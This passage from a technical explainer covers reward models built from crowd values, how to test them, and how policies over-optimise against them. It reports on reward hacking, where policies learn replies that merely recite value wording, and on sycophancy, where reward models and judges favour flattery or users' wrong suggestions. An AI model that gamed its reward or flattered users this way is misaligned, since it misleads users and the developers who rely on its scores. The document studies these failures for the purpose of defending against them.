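Once the second group was outnumbered two to one, the pooled model predicted that group's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss. With two models, the algorithm had sorted every simulated person correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with those of the original language model. By the smaller group's standards, the policy trained for the worst-off group won 60% of the time, while a policy trained on the 10 to 1 mixture won 45%. Fifty test prompts are too few to establish that gap, though two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. Real people are also unlikely to divide as clearly as these simulated groups, whose preferences came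 from two sets of instructions to GPT-4.

A very small group remains hard to serve because its reward model has little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated a small experiment with film reviews, in which the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked short ones. The method treated the groups almost equally only when the minority's share of the data reached about 20%. They propose learning a common set of features from everyone and only the weights on those features from each group, which raised win rates by up to 20% over the original method.

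Both methods also assume that the groups' scores are comparable. Adding 3 to every score in the strict parents' model would leave all its predictions unchanged, but the lenient parents would look worse off almost every time, and the policy would be trained for them. A developer first has to put the scores on a common scale, which requires a moral choice about what counts as equally bad for two groups. Training for the group that looks worst off also gives a small group with extreme views a great deal of power.

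*MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that the developer has to train several reward models and run reinforcement learning on top of them.

### A set of weights for each person

Groups are a crude description of people who agree about firmness but not about tone. *LoRe* (2025) instead gives every person their own mixture of a few shared reward components:

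$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

The components $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, and $w_{uk}$ is how much person $u$ cares about component $k$. Suppose one component measures firmness and another measures how much say the child gets. The timetable scores 2 on firmness and 0 on the child's say, and the jointly agreed plan scores 1 on both. A parent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the timetable 1.6 and the plan 1.0. A parent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives the timetable 0.4 and the plan 1.0.

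The method has to learn only $K$ weights for a new person, and ten comparisons can be enough to find them, according to research that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* cites. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that such methods treat each person's weights as exact and don't measure their uncertainty.

The most careful test of the idea on real people is discouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal departure from it, so that the personal part can be deleted to measure its contribution. On comparisons from 200 people in Community Alignment, deleting it changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The personal part had no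 reliable benefit in PRISM either.

Lack of data doesn't easily explain this. The median person in the Community Alignment sample had 225 comparisons, and restricting the test to people with at least 250 made no difference. For people who weren't in the training data, fitting personal weights to five comparisons gave accuracy about 1.2 points lower than using the population's average weights.

The method does recover individual tastes when the data contain them. For synthetic people with planted tastes, a person's own weights predicted 91% of their choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%. Adding an artificial taste to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%.

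*LoRe* did worse than the reward model it started from. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons but 61% on new ones, so it had mostly memorised them. Its published results were better, but Eldagla and colleagues report that a bug in the released data preparation affected those figures, citing correspondence with the paper's authors.

Chen and colleagues also found no benefit from personal weights in PRISM, but this doesn't show that people want the same things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) contains pairs of equally good responses that differ only in whether they meet a particular user's needs, and current reward models do poorly on them. Eldagla and colleagues also kept the underlying language model fixed, so they could have missed tastes that its internal features don't capture in a simple form.

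### Juries of modelled people

Once each person has a reward model, the models can vote on responses, as Rachel Freedman proposed in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (May 2026). A language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. Unlike a pooled score, this leaves a record of how each model voted and which rule decided the result.

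Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place rankings. Unlike under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the outcome under this rule.

The pipeline also allows for values that change. At intervals, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions, fits their weights on the old components and retires the oldest jurors. Freedman proved a limit on how far the jury can drift from the current population. The limit adds up the error in the jurors' weights, the error from having a finite jury, and a term for staleness:

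$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of past rounds that supply jurors, and $\delta$ is the most the population's values can move between rounds. With five rounds and $\delta = 0.1$, staleness adds at most 0.2. Keeping more rounds makes the jury larger, but its values are more out of date. This limit applies only to values that the original components can express. If parents came to care about something no component measures, new weights couldn't represent it.

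For the proof of concept, Freedman simulated populations from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by choosing how much each cares about six moral foundations, then had juries of 30 choose responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The fitted reward models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs as the simulated people would. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so for only one of three questions. On gender equality, a mixed jury most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under instant-runoff voting and the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda count.

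So the voting rule matters most when the jury is diverse, which is when a developer would want a jury. The experiment can't show whether a jury would represent real people, because Freedman specified how the jurors differed. The result of the study she co-authored with Eldagla and colleagues is also a problem for this design. If personal weights fitted to real comparisons carry no reliable information, jurors built from them will either vote alike or differ mostly because of noise.

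### Learning from a person's own words

A person's written views may be more informative than their comparisons. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, is an early example of using them. People in Britain were put in small groups, and each person wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. For each member, a reward model then took the question, that person's paragraph and one statement as input, and predicted how strongly the person would agree with the statement.

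A welfare function combined the predictions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into a score for the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the mean, values approaching 1 give the geometric mean, and very large values give the minimum. These are the rules compared earlier for combining considerations, applied here to people.

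Participants preferred the winning statements to those of a language model with only a prompt more than 70% of the time. In 41% of the rounds where people disagreed at the start, the system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. When the researchers secretly left out some members' paragraphs, those members agreed less with the result, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the statements did reflect what particular people had written. The study cost about £46,000.

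Changing the welfare function did not reliably change average agreement or the least satisfied member's agreement. Bakker and colleagues note that statements chosen by the mean already took minority views into account. The choice of function may matter more when no compromise wording exists.

Several of the researchers later worked on the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. It also predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and it lets members criticise the winning statement before it writes a revised one.

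A developer could use a values card in place of the paragraph, and the model would then need no comparisons from a new person. But it is risky to optimize advice for predicted agreement, because a reward model given "children need firm rules" would learn to score advice higher when it tells the person who wrote this that she is right.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a chatbot that tries to work out what a person means by a value such as respect. It shows the person a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks whether each one fits the value, and why. It then guesses which features the person is using to decide and suggests others to consider. Next, it asks about the example it is least certain how to classify. The finished reward model is a language model that judges new cases with the whole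 conversation in its prompt.

The same team's 2025 paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, reports two studies. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a grid was respectful to its neighbours. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger. The conversations averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second.

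| Method | Respect on the grid | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built through reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| The same without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection added 9 and 12 percentage points. The gain on driving is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 27 points. The dialogue used four to six examples per person, while the networks had 30 labels per person.

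Pooling worked well on driving but failed completely on respect, where people disagreed more. The conversations help explain why. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used exactly the same ones. A consideration that contained only the word "respect" would have hidden these differences.

There is still little evidence for scoring advice this way. The participants came from one university, and none of them judged a chatbot's replies. Some changed their definition of respect after the chatbot suggested an alternative. They may have come to understand their own values better, or the chatbot may have persuaded them. Running a language model on the full conversation for every judgement would also take a lot of computation during training.

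### One model for everyone, or one each?

Some researchers would give up on a common reward. Gârbacea (June 2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that an averaged reward serves a user who doesn't exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, everybody gets direct answers. A person in the minority on formality, detail and length gets a model that suits them on none of the three. She argues that personal models would serve that person better without making the majority worse off. She also cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

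The argument is persuasive for formality and length, but the evidence is weaker for values. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text generation, but that task differs from learning what someone believes good advice should consider.

She answers the objection that nobody can collect enough data per person by pointing to methods that adapt from a few examples. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Eldagla et al., 2026) is evidence against relying on a few comparisons. It found that models of individual annotators are more accurate for people whose opinions are popular, and that more labels from a person had no significant benefit. If this holds for reward models, personalisation would work worst for the minorities it is supposed to help.

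Personalisation puts users' privacy at risk even when it works. Gârbacea accepts that a system can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences about style. She recommends collecting less data and letting users see, correct and delete their profiles. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) offers a partial solution by learning shared components from anonymous feedback and then asking each new user a few questions, though the answers are still personal data.

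Personal models may also encourage flattery, because human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to correct disagreement, and a reward model fitted closely to one person could learn this preference. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites benmarks of personalised alignment in which sycophancy was one of the main failures across ten leading models, which sometimes agreed with advice that would harm the user. Gârbacea proposes that personalised systems should still show users other points of view, and replies that imposing the majority's norms is also manipulation. This reply shows that averaging has drawbacks, but it doesn't make flattery any less likely.

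Some questions need one shared answer. Gârbacea would personalise style freely, allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards, and keep facts, safety and anything that could harm other people the same for everyone. The homework prompt doesn't fit easily into this scheme because it is value-laden, but the boy has to live with the advice and never expressed a preference. A model that learns his mother's liking for penalties puts her autonomy ahead of his interests.

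Full personalisation would also defeat the main purpose of the moral graph. A parent who starts with value A may judge value B wiser once she reads about it, but a reward model fitted to her past choices would keep favouring A.

### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

Raters sometimes disagree for reasons that have little to do with values. If two replies say nearly the same thing, raters will split almost at random, and soft labels will keep the model from scoring the winner much higher. When only one person judged each pair, a margin can be used instead of soft labels.

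A predicted distribution of ratings can show which replies raters disagree about, even when nobody knows why they disagree. A developer could pick out the replies whose predicted ratings have two peaks and ask raters for their reasons. If parents turn out to mean different things by "responsibility", conversations like those in the reflective studies could bring out the meanings, and the developer could write each one as a separate attentional policy.

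Different preferences about length and tone can coexist, because one user's short answers don't affect anyone else. The simplest way to accommodate them is to let people ask for what they want. Chen and colleagues found that such requests matched people's ratings, while learned personal weights have not yet shown a benefit on the same data.

Group models and juries are suited to cases when stable camps have to share one answer, such as the default reply of a public service. The developer should publish the voting rule and check that there is enough data from the smallest camp. If the jury ranks replies instead of scoring them, the developer doesn't have to compare scores between groups.

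When a reward model is built on a crowd's values, the hardest disagreement is over which of two values should be used to score replies. Participants should settle this in the moral graph rather than leave it to weights inside the reward model. If they remain divided, the developer could keep two sets of values, one containing each disputed value, score replies against each set separately, and show the user the best reply under each.

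## Checking the reward model before it is used

A trained reward model scores every reply, even when it has misinterpreted the prompt. Developers usually start by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of new human labels that its scores predict correctly. An accuracy of, say, 68% means little by itself, because disagreement among the people labeling limits how high accuracy can go.

### The ceiling on accuracy

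If people split 70 to 30 on every pair of replies, a reward model that gives each reply a single score can match at most 70% of their individual choices, because it has to rank one reply higher and at least 30% of people chose the other. When the splits vary, the maximum is the average size of the majority. For example, it is 75% if half of the pairs split 90 to 10 and the rest split 60 to 40.

A developer can estimate the ceiling by having two raters judge each pair. If a share $p$ of people prefer one reply, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

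$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, two of them chosen at random will agree 58% of the time. An agreement rate of 58% across the whole test set means the reward model can predict at most 70% of individual choices if every pair is equally contested, and fewer if the splits vary. With a ceiling of 70%, a model that scores only 60% has failed to learn something that most people share, while one that scores 80% was probably trained on some of the test data.

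Testing against majority votes raises the highest score a reward model can expect, but that score is still below 100%. If 70% of the crowd prefers one reply in each pair and three raters vote, the majority will favour the less popular reply about 22% of the time, so even a perfect model would score only about 78%. With five raters, it would score about 84%.

Accuracy also depends on which replies are in the test. PRISM participants first compared replies from different models, then compared two replies from the same model in later turns. When Chen and colleagues applied weights fitted to the first kind of comparison to the second, the weights predicted people's choices only 54.8% of the time. Their pooled baseline had reached 65.8% on opening replies. The two figures come from different analyses, but two replies from the same model are usually more alike, and the model's identity no longer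 helps to tell them apart. During training, the reward model scores replies from a single policy, so the test set should contain several replies from the same model to each prompt.

### Accuracy by group

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time for a group that makes up 80% of the raters, and 45% of the time for the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 69\%$, which looks respectable even though the model does worse than chance for the smaller group.

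Small groups need more labels than their share of the population would supply. With 1,000 test labels, 200 would come from the smaller group, and the margin of error on its 45% would be about seven points. That is enough to show that the model does worse for this group than for the majority, but not that it does worse than chance. Showing that would take about 400 labels from the group, and more if each person contributed several.

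The highest possible accuracy can also differ between groups. If members of the smaller group split 60 to 40 among themselves, a single score can match at most 60% of their judgments. The developer should therefore compare the model's accuracy for each group with that group's maximum, and treat a much larger shortfall in one group as a failure.

Developers usually divide raters by age, sex and politics. For a model built on values, they should also divide raters by which consideration they favoured. In the homework example, if the model predicts adherence labels much better for supporters of A (set firm rules) than for supporters of C (help the child take responsibility), it has probably learned how A's supporters read the cards.

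### Finding the stage that fails

An overall figure doesn't show whether the system retrieved the wrong values or misjudged how well a reply carried out the right ones. Suppose it matches a prompt to the correct context 90% of the time, and its adherence labels are right 85% of the time when the match is correct. If a wrong match leaves a coin toss, the share of correct labels is

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.50 = 81.5\%$$

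This assumes yes-or-no labels, a correct consideration set for every context, and adherence labels that are as accurate on hard-to-match prompts as on easy ones. Changing these assumptions changes the result by a few points.

| Assumption | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| A wrong match leaves a coin toss | 81.5% |
| After a wrong match, 70% of labels are still right, because good replies tend to meet many considerations | 83.5% |
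| After a wrong match, only 30% are right, because the wrong value favours the opposite advice | 79.5% |
| The consideration set is also wrong for 10% of correctly matched prompts, which leaves a coin toss | 78.4% |
| Adherence labels average 85%, but would be only 60% accurate on the prompts that the system mismatches | 84.0% |

To measure the stages separately, the developer can have people write the correct context for each test prompt and supply it to the system. Any remaining errors then come from selection or scoring. If the developer also supplies the correct consideration set, the remaining errors come from scoring alone. In the first row, perfect matching would raise the total only to 85%, while perfect adherence labels would raise it to 95%, so it makes sense to spend money on better labels first.

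The test labels have to come from people. If the same matching step and judge model produced both the training labels and the test labels, the reward model could repeat all their mistakes and still appear to be right. Calibrating the judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Random label errors partly cancel out in training, but the reward model will learn an error that occurs every time.

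### Swap tests

Swap tests check whether the model uses the consideration it receives, by changing one thing at a time.

| Keep fixed | Change | A sound model's score | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strict timetable | The consideration, from A to C | Falls | Hardly moves |
| The strict timetable | The wording of A, with the same meaning | Hardly moves | Rises or falls sharply |
| Consideration C | A reply that names the value, to one that acts on it | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
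| Consideration C and the advice itself | Length, layout or praise for the parent | Hardly moves | Rises |

For the third test, one reply might tell the parent that the boy must "take ownership" of his work, and the other might suggest letting him choose when to start, without mentioning responsibility. A model that has learned only the card's wording will favour the first reply. The developer should write such pairs for many cards, including cards left out of training, and confirm that people prefer the second reply in each pair.

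Rewriting a reply to change one feature can change others too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, partly corrected for this by having a language model rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so the model's other changes were less likely to explain a difference in score. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, so the researchers could compare the scores with human preferences.

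### Shortcuts

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how four reward models and three language models used as judges respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

A reward model's strong preference for a feature may be fine if people share it. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of the pairs testing lists. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. The judge models chose the flattering reply in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

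The study didn't test moral vocabulary, but its results on jargon and vagueness are a reason to test it. For example, "Support his growth as a responsible individual" sounds thoughtful but doesn't commit the parent to any specific action. A developer could add phrases like this to a reply without changing its advice, then check whether the reward model's score rises more than people's judgements do.

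*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data that discouraged this, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. All five gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Such a model would penalise advice for being honest about its limits, even if the crowd wanted that honesty.

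The researchers also had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that each model otherwise judged correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. In the homework example, the parent's wording suggests firm control, so a model with this bias might favour replies that carry out A even when participants chose B (understand why the child refuses) and C.

Human raters take some of the same shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. A reward model can therefore agree with raters partly because both favor longer responses. The swap pairs should include some that raters have examined slowly, with the attentional policies in front of them.

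Removing a shortcut needs its own test. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked each one and subtracting it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed. The same method failed for agreement with users, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

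A fix that appears to remove a bias can instead move it to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a policy. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The paper proves that no score on a fixed test set can always distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. It also reviews 30 published methods, none of which was reported with enough evidence to tell the two apart.

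One recommended check is to test the reward model on responses it has selected. Before training a policy, a developer could generate 64 replies to each prompt with each of two language models, keep the highest-scoring ones, and compare their length, confidence and flattery with the average reply's. If a corrected reward model picks shorter replies that flatter the parent more, the correction has failed. The test also gives an early warning of how accuracy may fall once a policy is trained against the scores.

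### Values from the base model

A reward model can retain some of what its underlying language model learned from its original training text, even after training on a crowd's labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

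The ten models the researchers tested differed widely, even when their developers had trained them for similar purposes. Some also gave very low scores to words for Black people, Jews and gay people, which the researchers suggest could be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful content. A developer can check for this with another swap test that changes the family's religion or ethnicity in a reply and keeps the advice the same.

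One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up using word lists compiled by psychologists and 54 versions of the prompt. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", higher. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before they were trained to follow instructions.

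The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

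These numbers make it hard to claim that a reward model's scores are the crowd's. The 2024 moral graph came from 500 people, and even a generous labelling effort might produce only 32,000 adherence judgements. Where those judgements don't settle how to score a reply, the score will depend on the base model's tendencies. Even when the consideration is an input, these tendencies could affect how the model interprets it. A model that leans towards agency might interpret C as letting the boy run his own affairs, while one that leans towards communion might interpret it as getting him to do his part for the family.

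The evidence is limited because most of it concerns one-word answers to very general questions, and the reward models that the researchers trained had only two or three billion parameters. There is also no way to convert 100,000 preference pairs into an equivalent number of adherence labels. A developer can test the effect directly by training two reward models on the same labels, each starting from a different base model. If the two disagree about held-out replies much more often than two training runs from the same base model do, the labels haven't determined the scores.

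A reward model can predict the crowd's judgements accurately without having learned much from the crowd's labels, because the base model may have agreed with the crowd from the start. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* describes a method for getting base models to label moral statements without human help, by searching for labels that predict one another and don't conflict. On one collection of everyday moral judgements, these labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. For three of the four, fine-tuning on the models' labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

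A reward model could pass a held-out test while having learned almost nothing from participants, because the base model may already agree with them. One control is to give the untrained base model the same considerations and replies, and subtract its accuracy from the trained model's. Cases where the base model and the participants disagree are the most informative. If the trained model still agrees with the base model in those cases, it matches the participants' judgments only where the base model already did.

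### What public benchmarks measure

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues complained that developers rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Public benchmarks have since made comparison much easier. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most of the test requires a model to score the one correct response above three others, so guessing earns 25%. The six subjects are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers.

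The scores are useful for choosing among finished models. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers on other tasks. The score was less good at predicting results after reinforcement learning. An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

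RewardBench 2 includes neither a crowd nor considerations. Malik and colleagues measured correctness because human preferences are subjective, and they kept the safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. These are sensible choices for a general benchmark, but they leave out prompts like the one about homework. Other benchmarks have different gaps. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether a model detects subtle changes in content and is unaffected by changes in style, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

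A high rank on RewardBench 2 doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The top-ranked model was among the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and it favoured users' wrong suggestions 31% of the time. A developer could still run the benchmark before and after training on values. A large drop in score would mean the model had lost general abilities it needs, such as noticing a false claim in otherwise caring advice.

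The questions with several correct answers are the most relevant part. For "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. The same rule could apply when participants remain divided between values B and C. Replies that carry out either value well should score close together and far above a reply that carries out neither.

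### Showing the scores to participants

The people who supplied the values can find faults that none of these tests would reveal. In the CoVal study, returning participants ranked new responses, but a preference between responses doesn't show whether someone accepts the reasons behind a score. In a fuller audit, each participant would read a prompt and two replies, then judge which reply better carries out the considerations the group chose. Participants would see the scores only after answering, since people who see them first may defer to them.

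The developer should pick some replies at random, to estimate how often the scores are wrong, and others on which the swap tests or different base models gave conflicting results. The two replies in each comparison should be about equally long. New people should judge the same cases, because the original participants may defend a process they enjoyed.

Some participants will not return for the later survey. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up to PRISM that recruited about a third of the original participants (530 of 1,500) two years later. If people who felt badly represented are less likely to return, the survey will overstate approval. The developer can check for this by comparing the returning participants' first survey answers with everyone else's, and by inviting more people whose values lost in the ranking.

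Participants should also say why they object to a score. A parent might say that the system misunderstood her situation, which points to an error in context matching, or that the group had chosen different values, which points to an error in selection. If she accepts the values but says that a reply only talks about responsibility, the adherence score is wrong. A supporter of A might agree that the timetable does badly on C but reject C as the standard. Retraining the reward model can't resolve that objection, so the developer should raise it with the participants the next time they compare values.

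## Training a language model against the reward model

A developer can use a finished reward model to choose among a policy's replies or to train the policy to write higher-scoring ones. Either way, the developer is looking for the replies that the reward model rates highest, which include the ones it overrates most.

### Three ways to use the scores

In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ replies to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, so a developer can replace a consideration without retraining the policy. But each answer takes more computation. Checking 16 replies against 12 attentional policies takes 192 judgements.

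Reinforcement learning moves that cost into training. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, over many rounds. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The drift $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the replies that the trained policy writes, measured in nats. If the trained policy writes each of its replies twice as often as the starting model did, it has drifted by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A smaller $\beta$ allows more drift.

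The developer can also score several replies to each prompt, pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one, and train the policy on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that too much direct training on preference pairs can also make the policy worse, and that correcting for reply length didn't solve the problem.

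### The best of 16 replies

Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 16 scores averages about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each supplies half of that average. The chosen reply is therefore better than an average one by about 1.25 on average, half of what its score would indicate if there were no error.

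The drift for best of $n$ has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this gives about 1.84 nats.

| Replies, $n$ | Drift (nats) | Expected quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Quality never falls in this table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that independent normal errors can make a reward model overestimate quality but can't make more optimisation harmful. If quality does fall, the errors must have some other distribution or depend on the kind of reply.

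### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution has heavy tails if very large errors are much more common than under a normal curve. One example is the density $\frac{2}{\pi(1+e^2)^2}$, which also has a standard deviation of 1. If errors follow this density, how good is a reply that scores 6 likely to be?

With normal errors, a score of 6 most likely comes from a quality of 3 and an error of 3. An average reply with an error of 6 is about 8,100 times less likely. With the heavy-tailed errors, an average reply with an error of 6 is between six and seven times more likely than a quality of 3 and an error of 3.

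| Score of the chosen reply | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

The winning score rises with $n$, and with heavy tails the chosen reply eventually becomes little better than a random one. At a score of 2, though, the heavy-tailed reward model looks like the better of the two, so a test on ordinary replies could miss the problem.

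Quality can fall below the starting level if the reward model's errors favour bad replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three replies, which the starting model writes 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. For the homework prompt, the first could be a workable plan, the second a list of general tips, and the third a reply that recites a values card. Suppose the reward model scores them 0.55, 0.40 and 0.65 (invented scores). Under the penalised objective, the best policy writes each reply with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$.

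| $\beta$ | Drift (nats) | Replies that recite | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 2% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 8% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 22% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

This is over-optimisation. The reward model correctly scores the plan above the tips, and at first training mostly replaces tips with plans, but then it replaces plans with recitals. An inaccurate reward model doesn't always cause over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

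### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Paying people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. With $d$ for the square root of the drift, the gold score followed

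$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta' \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best of $n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the drift.

Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The models were small by current standards, so the threshold may have changed, but a few hundred labels may still be too few. Gao and colleagues thought quality fell mainly because the replies had become unlike those in the reward model's training data.

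In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question of data with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derived a limit on the possible gain in quality, which grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed drift. Once $K$ is well above $\ln M$, more optimisation can't help. More data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons would raise the limit by about 3%. In the experiments, the peak gain for the smallest reward model matched $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), though plain $\ln M$ did almost as well (0.990).

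Aouad and colleagues used best of $n$ and reweighted sampled replies to imitate reinforcement learning, without training a policy. They also took their labels from a gold model, so neither study measures the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues describe this gap as a separate source of over-optimisation.

### Policies that exploit written criteria

A reward built from attentional policies is more like a checklist than a single learned preference. Two studies from 2026 trained language models on checklists for medical and scientific questions, with a judge model marking whether each criterion was met.

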